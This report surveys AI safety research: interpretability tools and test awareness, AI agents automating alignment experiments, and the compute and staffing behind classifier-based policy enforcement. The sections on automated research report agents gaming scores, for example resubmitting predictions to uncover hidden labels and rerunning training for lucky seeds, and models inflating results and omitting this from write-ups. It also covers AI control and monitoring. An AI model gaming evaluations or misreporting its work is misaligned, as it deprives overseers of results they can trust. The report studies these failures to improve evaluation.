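NLA explanations can also contain fabricated details. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a poetry prompt that didn't contain it. Anthropic's researchers therefore give more weight to themes that recur across neighbouring tokens than to single details, and try to confirm important findings by other means. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, its NLA explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched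 the training data and found faulty examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. NLA explanations showed signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader reads explanations much as people do, but not that the explanations are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also varied how realistic the tests looked, and found that measured awareness generally fell or stayed level as realism rose. They recommend using the percentages only for comparisons. So a few days of expert work can make thousands of automated readings more trustworthy, but designing the checks still takes people who understand how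 the readings could mislead.

### From open models to closed ones

Most outside researchers can use these methods only on open-weight models, so the safety value of their work depends partly on how much of it applies to closed models. The methods seem to transfer well. Google DeepMind's team says that nothing broke when researchers scaled SAEs up to frontier models, and researchers have used both activation oracles and NLAs on Claude as well as on open-weight models. Access still determined who could do the work on Claude. In *Activation Oracles*, three coauthors ran all the Claude Haiku experiments, and the same three are the lead authors on Anthropic's NLA paper.

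Trained tools are much less portable. An SAE is built for a certain number of activations in a certain arrangement, so it can't be used on a different model. It may also work less well on a later version of the same model. Smith and colleagues found that the Gemma Scope SAEs they started with were worse at recognising harmful requests until they trained them further on the chat model's own conversations. Even within a single model, results can depend on where the tool is trained. In Anthropic's investigation, descriptions from an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden motive, while those from one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only specific habits.

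It is less clear how often a discovery about one model holds for another. Anthropic used circuit tracing to show that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers a rhyme such as "rabbit" before it starts the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same planning in Claude Opus 4.6. When they edited the NLA's explanation to be about a mouse and used the difference to steer the model, the rhyme changed about half the time. This is good evidence that the behaviour persisted across two generations of Claude, but both models are closed and come from the same company, so the result is little help in predicting whether a finding on Gemma would hold for Claude.

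There seems to be no published study of how many findings from open-weight models hold for a closed frontier model. Outside researchers could write down their predictions and share their code, and a lab could run the code on its own model and publish all the results, including failures. This would take little compute if the predictions involved probes or steering vectors, but it would need the lab's consent and some of its researchers' time. It would also need a fair number of predictions, because if 15 out of 20 held, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 51% to 91%.

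## Can alignment research be bought with compute?

Some alignment research can be bought with compute. When a computer can score the result, AI agents can invent training methods, test hundreds of them and beat the methods people suggest, all for less than $20,000. They do much worse on open-ended questions, where an expert has to judge the answer, and a larger budget doesn't seem to fix that. Alignment research has many of these questions, including whether a new model is safe to release.

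### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers want the strong model to become better than the weak one, but if it only imitates the weak model, it copies the weak model's mistakes.

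They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling score − weak teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after it has trained on the weak teacher's labels. The ceiling is the score the same model reaches when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student performs as well as its teacher, 1 means it reaches the ceiling, and a negative value means it is worse than the teacher. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right about 65% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means about 79%.

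Calculating the PGR requires correct labels, which the experimenters have and hide from the agents. When an AI knows more than its supervisors, those labels may not be available to anyone. The measure therefore works for practice problems, and researchers have to hope that the methods that score well on it also work where it can't be calculated.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. Both were open-weight and small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. Each copy of Claude had its own isolated workspace but could post findings on a shared forum, exchange code with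 the others, and send predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 agent-hours of work cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

Many of the agents' methods are easy to follow. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student on the labels the teacher is most confident about and adds the others later. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, partly by checking it against the strong model's own preference before training, and then trains on corrected labels.

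The researchers also tried two of the methods on new subjects. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

The label-correcting method scored almost perfectly on small models, but on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model trained with Anthropic's own systems, it gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of eliciting them might have worked. They tried only one method, with one simple way of eliciting preferences, so the result is weak evidence against automated research in general.

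### What people still did

Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. The agents also did worse with more detailed guidance, both when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps and when the agents had to choose from a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

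Making the score hard to game was more work. For the coding task, for example, the researchers balanced correct and incorrect answers at every difficulty level, so that a model couldn't guess from the difficulty alone. The agents still found ways to get a higher score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
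- On coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- Agents trained with many random seeds (the starting numbers for a run's random choices), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next.
- Agents changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted. If the PGR went up, they had found the correct label.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries that used them and ran the main search on the chat task because it was harder to game. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

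More compute gives agents more chances to find real improvements, but also to find flaws in the scoring. How much compute is worth buying therefore depends on how well people have built the test.

### Was the comparison fair?

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, their time would have cost $16,800. So the agents cost far less per hour but about as much in total, and they recovered four times as much of the gap.

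The work also differed, because the researchers tuned methods from earlier papers while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit to the test as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues admit that this turned it into a practice test, so 0.97 overstates the agents' performance. The results on mathematics and coding are better guides to what the agents discovered.

An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a larger group of people. It had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. For each method, they could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The score combined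 three to five public benchmarks, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Even if five agents ran for that long, their use of Claude would cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, not counting the chips for training. One person working for eight hours cost $1,200.

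However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of two points, the best of 150 would be about five points too high on average, and the best of four human ideas only about two. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents. But they found that for all ten problems, the agents' methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which luck can't easily explain.

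They also tested whether people could help by choosing the direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The vague suggestions that helped Opus 4.6 may therefore matter less for newer models.

The follow-up's most practical result came from training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with some 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so 65% probably overstates its success, but this is much stronger evidence of practical value than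 the half-point gain in April.

Neither study needed compute on the scale of a frontier lab. Safety research's 6% share of Anthropic's research compute suggests that it uses about $400 million of compute in three months, which would pay for some 22,000 experiments like the one in April. Anthropic is much more likely to run out of problems whose results can be scored reliably than to run out of compute.

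### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no such score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for chips.

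The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken chip environments and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but found the data badly chosen and the conclusions unsupported.

According to the logs, the agent working on personas settled on an approach after five of the roughly 42 hours it had planned for exploration. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It later argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, although it had tested only a handful of designs. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

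Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably have made no difference. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another study of research agents, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. A repeat of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear, because that agent used up its budget in just over two days and had little left for its final experiments and the paper. However, it made many of the same mistakes while it still had money.

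Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Still, scores of 2 and 1 are too low for a little bias to explain.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. That technique, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours, or about $9,000 of compute at $3 an hour. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after Epoch adjusted for how much the method slowed training, and 35% without that adjustment. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

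Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Anyone who delegates research to such agents has to check every result, and by Amdahl's law, that checking limits how much time the agents can save.

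Epoch's task had a score, so the lack of one can't explain the failure. The higher standard of comparison probably explains more. In April, Anthropic's agents had to beat older methods that recovered about a fifth of the gap, which left plenty of room for clever combinations of known ideas. Epoch started from a strong baseline and asked for an improvement as large as a good new paper's. Carrying out an idea was also difficult. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its result.

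Models are improving quickly, and Owen and Bye say the recent ones score far better than models from a year earlier would have. But even the newest are unreliable at work that takes judgement. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the best models averaged 65% on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

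### The Sweet Lesson

Compute can also go into the safety method itself. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" is that general methods which make use of more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. The essay *The Sweet Lesson* draws a conclusion for safety: a good safety method should also get better as compute grows. Its examples include:

- Debate, in which AI models argue over an answer. A longer and deeper debate should make a judge more confident that the winning side is honest.
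- AI control, which assumes that a model may be working against its developer and tries to stop it from doing harm. Researchers have one team attack the safeguards and another defend them, and more rounds should give a better estimate of how often an attack would succeed.
- Deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about its rules before it answers. More reasoning should lead to safer answers.

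This works only if the method is safe in the ideal case, with unlimited compute. If a dishonest debater can always hide the truth in complicated arguments, a longer debate only uses more compute. The essay proposes that theorists work out what happens in the ideal case and experimenters check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions.

Where the compute goes also matters. Research on reward models, which score a model's answers during training, shows that if training continues long enough, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers starts to fall. This gap is smaller with a larger reward model. Extra compute can therefore make a model worse if it all goes into raising the score, but can help if some of it goes into a better reward model.

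In his talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Stephen McAleer takes a position similar to the essay's. He argues that alignment needs techniques that scale with the compute used for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Noam Brown gave the talk on McAleer's behalf and noted some disagreements. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* recommends working on problems that more capable models won't solve anyway, partly because safety may get only a small share of compute once AI does most AI research.

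These arguments are a good reason to prefer debate or control to a method that needs an expert for every case. They don't show that any of the methods is safe in the ideal case, so somebody still has to find out whether one is.

### Why alignment results are hard to verify

Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think checking results is the main obstacle to automating alignment. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The researchers are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

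In capability research, a lab can train a model, measure what it can do and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it applies to the model they care about. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes in this kind of judgement, but in alignment a lab might discover the mistake only after it has released a dangerous model.

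People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their results are not independent. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Agents then produce ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is. The chance of danger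 is then about 5%. Doubling the number of papers would leave it at about 5%, so the lab would gain more from having one person test the assumption.

The follow-up to Anthropic's experiment has a mild form of this problem. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. The process found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, but it would miss any trick the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

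If agents found a weak-to-strong supervision method that worked across many subjects, Anthropic hopes it could use the method to train agents to judge fuzzy work, such as whether a research plan is any good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that plans of this kind have a gap, because researchers can't directly measure whether training on easy cases carries over to a task whose results nobody can judge. Researchers would need either a reliable theory of when it carries over or a better way to evaluate the hard task.

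There may also be little time to close that gap. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports using AI for safety research but predicts no clear interval between the arrival of expert-level AI researchers and the wide release of powerful agents. It also argues that safety is unlikely to depend on one brilliant idea that an AI scientist could find.

### How far agents get on different tasks

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates designing and running experiments, conceptual work on what to aim for and how to measure it, and making particular models more aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. The results so far agree, but they vary a lot even among experimental tasks:

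| Task | How researchers can score it | What agents have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Automatically, with hidden labels | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for two people |
| Reducing known failures, such as sycophancy | Automatically, with several benchmarks and an audit | Beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared |
| Inventing a training technique as good as a recent paper's | Automatically, but people must check novelty and lucky reruns | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
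| Finding a model's hidden motive | Reliably only when researchers planted the motive | 12–15% success with the best automated interpretability tool |
| Answering an open-ended research question | By expert review | Two papers, both rejected |
| Deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release | No safe direct test | No comparable result |

Agents have done best on tasks where they can get their work scored thousands of times for little money. People have to do more of the checking for tasks further down the table. The last row is the decision that all the other work is supposed to inform.

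### From producing ideas to designing evaluations

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without gaming them. The evidence supports this conclusion for problems that already have a good way to score results. Agents produce ideas for a few dollars an hour, and in the August study, starting from experienced researchers' ideas made no difference.

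That study also shows how much work a good evaluation takes. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues therefore had to find and validate several benchmarks for each failure, keep another hidden, check for damage to other abilities and monitor for cheating. METR's November test of models' proposals suggests that models can't yet take over this design work.

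The claim is too broad for alignment research as a whole. Epoch's test had a score, but the agents still lacked a good enough idea or couldn't make one work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers had already identified many of the problems, but the agents couldn't find a way to address them. A lab working on questions like these still needs researchers who can recognise when an approach isn't working and think of a better one.

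Compute could become scarce again as the failures that matter take longer to appear. A hundred 30-minute attempts, each on one chip, use 50 chip-hours and cost about $150 at $3 an hour. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days, a hundred attempts cost $21,600. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to progress more slowly than capabilities for this reason. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are a different problem, because a lab's agents have nothing to improve until someone recognises the failure and builds a test for it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) covers only misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure.

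## How much policy enforcement can machines do?

Machines can do nearly all the screening and much of the routine enforcement. People still write the rules, hear appeals and decide cases where a mistake would be serious. Compute also affects how many people a lab needs, because most of the cases sent to reviewers can be false alarms, which a more accurate model filters out before anyone reads them.

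OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the middle of the process. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. They dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, and in the most serious cases OpenAI notifies the police. With the steps before and after, there are seven stages:

| Stage | Who or what does the work | Main limit |
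|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | Policy staff and outside experts | People |
| Train a classifier | Models generate examples, experts check them | People, then compute |
| Screen traffic | Small classifiers | Compute |
| Escalate | A larger model rereads what the first one flagged | Compute |
| Review | Trained staff | People, in numbers that depend on the classifiers' accuracy |
| Ban or report | Software can close accounts, staff decide whether to call the police | People, for police reports |
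| Hear appeals | Staff, with help from software | People |

### From a rule to a classifier

A usable rule has to describe what it allows as carefully as what it forbids. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an open-weight classifier, shows how much detail this can require. The classifier's developers divided their written policy into many subcategories and paired harmful examples with harmless ones close to the boundary. The classifier returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and the most likely category. But when it makes a mistake, the developers can trace it to a subcategory and generate more examples there. A model can write these examples in bulk once someone has decided whether they should count as harmful or harmless.

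Traditional classifiers take more labour than models that read a written policy. Staff collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand, and the classifier infers the rule from them. If the rule changes, staff have to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that read the policy each time they judge a message, so staff can change a rule by editing the text. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts.

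This approach saves staff time when rules change but uses more compute on every message. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, and suggests the extra labelling may be worthwhile for complex risks.

### What classifiers cost to run

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, the weapons filters that its bounties tested, increased compute costs by an estimated 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* bases this estimate on the number of tokens each classifier would read and write for 1,000 random exchanges from Claude.ai. Anthropic puts the added compute for the 2026 successors at about 1%.

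Cunningham and colleagues published relative costs that can be used to check the second figure. The third column below multiplies these costs by 23.7%. The results are approximate because the comparison used a rebuilt version of the first system.

| Classifier system | Compute relative to previous generation | Implied added compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% |
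| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 35.6% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Newest version, for commercial use | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The result, 0.8%, is close to Anthropic's 1%. Most of the reduction in compute comes from running the more compute-intensive classifier less often. In the two-stage version, the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. Together they use 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic.

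The newest version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe on activations the model already produces. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Because the probe adds almost no compute and sends only 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, the extra compute falls from 43% to about 5.5%, which matches the eightfold reduction they report. However, a company that builds a product on someone else's closed model can't add a probe itself.

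Anthropic reports that its newest system cut the refusal rate by 87%, from 0.38% with the original classifiers to 0.05%, but the size of the drop depends on the baseline. The rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073%, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems also refused less than the newest one.

The 1% figure is only part of the compute that enforcement uses. It applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would add a higher percentage to a model that takes less compute to run. It also covers only one group of rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers running at once, each a version of Claude that looks for a different kind of violation.

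The difference in cost between the two generations of classifiers could still be large. Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026. Using classifiers as expensive as the first generation on all that traffic would have added at most $700 million, compared with at most $30 million for classifiers that increased compute costs by 1%.

OpenAI's best-known figure uses a different denominator. In October 2025, it said that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This was the highest value, not an average, and OpenAI didn't define "total compute". To compare it with Anthropic's figures, an added cost *a* has to become a share of the total:

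share of total = a / (1 + a)

| System | Added to other compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers | 23.7% | 19% |
| Anthropic's 2026 successors | 1% | 1% |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, highest launch | 19% | 16% |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own models | 20% | 17% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It covers monitoring for misbehaviour by models rather than by users, which has to follow long sequences of reasoning and tool use. OpenAI later extended this monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". Screening may therefore become more expensive again as users give agents longer tasks, even though screening a short chat is now very cheap.

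A classifier also helps only with traffic that reaches it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For almost a year, the biological classifiers did not screen about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 people working for data vendors, because the traffic was labeled "internal use". Neither a better classifier nor more reviewers would have uncovered this, since unscreened traffic produces no flags. Finding the gap required checking which traffic the classifiers covered, and a simple automated comparison of exchanges served with exchanges screened might have been enough.

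### How accuracy sets the headcount

An invented example shows how classifier errors turn into jobs. Suppose users send a service 1 billion messages a day, and 0.01% of them, or 100,000, break the rules. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The number of reviewers on duty each day is:

reviewers = N × [b × r + (1 − b) × f] / c

Here N is the number of messages, b the share that break the rules, r the share of those the classifier catches, f the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, and c the number of cases a reviewer can handle in a day. The classifier correctly flags 95,000 messages and wrongly flags 999,900, about 1.09 million in total. With c at 400, the service needs 2,737 reviewers, and more than 90% of the messages they read are harmless.

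Now add a second model that rereads the flagged messages and removes 99% of the false flags but no correct ones. About 105,000 flags remain, and 262 reviewers can handle them. Other changes to the example have very different effects:

| Change to the original example | Flags per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,094,900 | 2,737 |
| Half as many messages break the rules | 1,047,450 | 2,619 |
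| Half as many false flags | 594,950 | 1,487 |
| Second model removes 99% of false flags | 104,999 | 262 |
| No false flags at all | 95,000 | 238 |

Halving the amount of rule-breaking reduces the number of reviewers needed by only 4%, while halving the false flags reduces it by 46%. The headcount therefore depends largely on accuracy, which a lab can improve with more compute. The second model reads only 0.11% of messages, so even if it costs 100 times as much per message as the first classifier, it adds 11% to the cost of screening.

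A second model could plausibly remove 99% of false flags. In Anthropic's newest system, the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so the second stage clears about 99% of what reaches it. The invented example also assumes that the second model never removes a correct flag, which is more optimistic. If it removed 2% of them, the service would miss 1,900 violations a day in addition to the 5,000 that the first classifier misses.

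Once the false flags are nearly gone, more compute barely reduces the number of reviewers needed. The remaining 238 reviewers read real violations, and the service can do without them only if it lets software act alone. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers can refuse a message without human review because the user loses only one answer if the refusal is wrong. With a wrong ban, the user loses their account, and a wrong report can send the police to someone's home.

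The assumed pace of 400 cases in an eight-hour day gives a reviewer 72 seconds for each, which may be enough for spam but not for a possible threat to someone's life. If 1% of the correct flags, or 950 cases, each needed an hour's investigation, they would take another 119 people. Covering seven days a week with staff who work five would also raise the number of reviewers from 262 to about 367, before holidays and sick leave.

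### Bans and appeals

Anthropic's account bans have grown far faster than any review team could. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. The company's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (2025 edition), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition).

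Anthropic's ban figures don't separate bans for dangerous requests from bans for breaking its terms of service or creating an account in an unsupported country, so the eightfold rise in six months doesn't mean that harmful use grew that much. Software can identify many accounts in the last two groups without reading a conversation.

Checking 11.4 million bans at 72 seconds each would take 228,000 hours, the work of about 250 people at 900 hours each over the six months. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 2,000 people. That is well over five times Olson's count of safety staff at four labs, so Anthropic can't plausibly give every ban a careful human review without a large contract workforce.

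Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. Reviewing each appeal for ten minutes would take about 66,000 hours, or the work of about 74 people over that period. Appeals therefore let a lab focus its reviewers on the bans that users dispute, about 3.5% of the total here.

Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, up from 4.2% in the second half of 2024. Its systems may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, 1.2 million users would have lost their accounts unfairly. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But some wrongly banned users never appeal, so the 42,000 reversals are likely an undercount. Having people review a random sample of bans would give a much better estimate, and a sample of 2,000 at ten minutes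 each would take only about 330 hours.

Reports of child sexual abuse show how much machines can do when the question is precise. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, in which software compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. This needs little compute and no new judgement about the image. A classifier for previously unknown images produced another 2,018 reports. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar conduct, where context matters much more.

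OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the same centre in those six months, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, more than eight times Anthropic's number. The companies have different products and numbers of users, so the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI searches more thoroughly. OpenAI's page doesn't give totals for bans or appeals, and neither company's page gives the number of human reviewers. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a rise in bans comes from better software, more staff or less careful review.

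### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She went on to kill five children and a teacher at a secondary school, then killed herself, DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not alerted the police.

According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. O'Leary writes that OpenAI closed the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a police referral. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

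On this account, the decision was mainly a failure of policy rather than capacity. The classifier found the conversation and people had time to discuss it. With twice the compute or twice the reviewers, OpenAI would still have applied the same threshold. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under its newer criteria, which no longer expect a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Alternatively, the staff may have misjudged the case even by the old criteria. Outsiders can't easily tell because, according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province sued the company in California in September.

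Detection did fail at another point, when OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed a second account the shooter had opened. The company found the account only after her name became public. Better software might have caught it, and OpenAI promised to improve the system, periodically reassess its automated detection thresholds, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

Another safeguard could be to recheck old bans each time staff change a rule. O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before the attack, a recheck against them could have brought the case back to a reviewer. A model could do the first pass cheaply.

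From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred users to the police or other authorities more than 200 times, which is only two or three referrals a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Even if OpenAI considered 1,000 borderline cases a quarter and had a dozen people spend an hour on each, the work would take about 27 full-time staff, which a company of its size can afford. It is harder to know whether the staff decide correctly, since planned attacks are rare and nobody may ever learn what a user would have done.

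A lower threshold also puts more innocent people at risk. According to Rijo, one of OpenAI's referrals concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his questions, without ChatGPT's replies. More compute can't settle how many such detentions are acceptable to prevent one attack. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for AI companies, which would give that choice to government, but labs would still need people to apply the threshold.

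OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, with data on violence and on how well its safeguards work. It hasn't committed to including bans, error rates or referrals by country. Rates of arrest, dismissal and error would be more useful than the number of referrals alone, because a company can raise that number by reporting weaker cases.

### Grok's sexualised images

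In early 2026, users made sexualised images with xAI's chatbot Grok, a case that raises the question of staffing more directly. Olson estimated in March that xAI had two or three safety staff. According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk, the company's founder, has said that it has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. Mowshowitz considers that a serious mistake. The two reports are consistent, but engineers elsewhere in the company may still have spent part of their time on safeguards.

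OpenAI says it uses Safety Reasoner to check the output of its image generator and its video model Sora 2 step by step, and to block unsafe results in real time. With enough compute, a filter like this can check millions of images faster than any human team could, so a service doesn't need a reviewer for every image. The filter still needs a rule about which images to block, and people to test it and correct it when users get results the company didn't intend.

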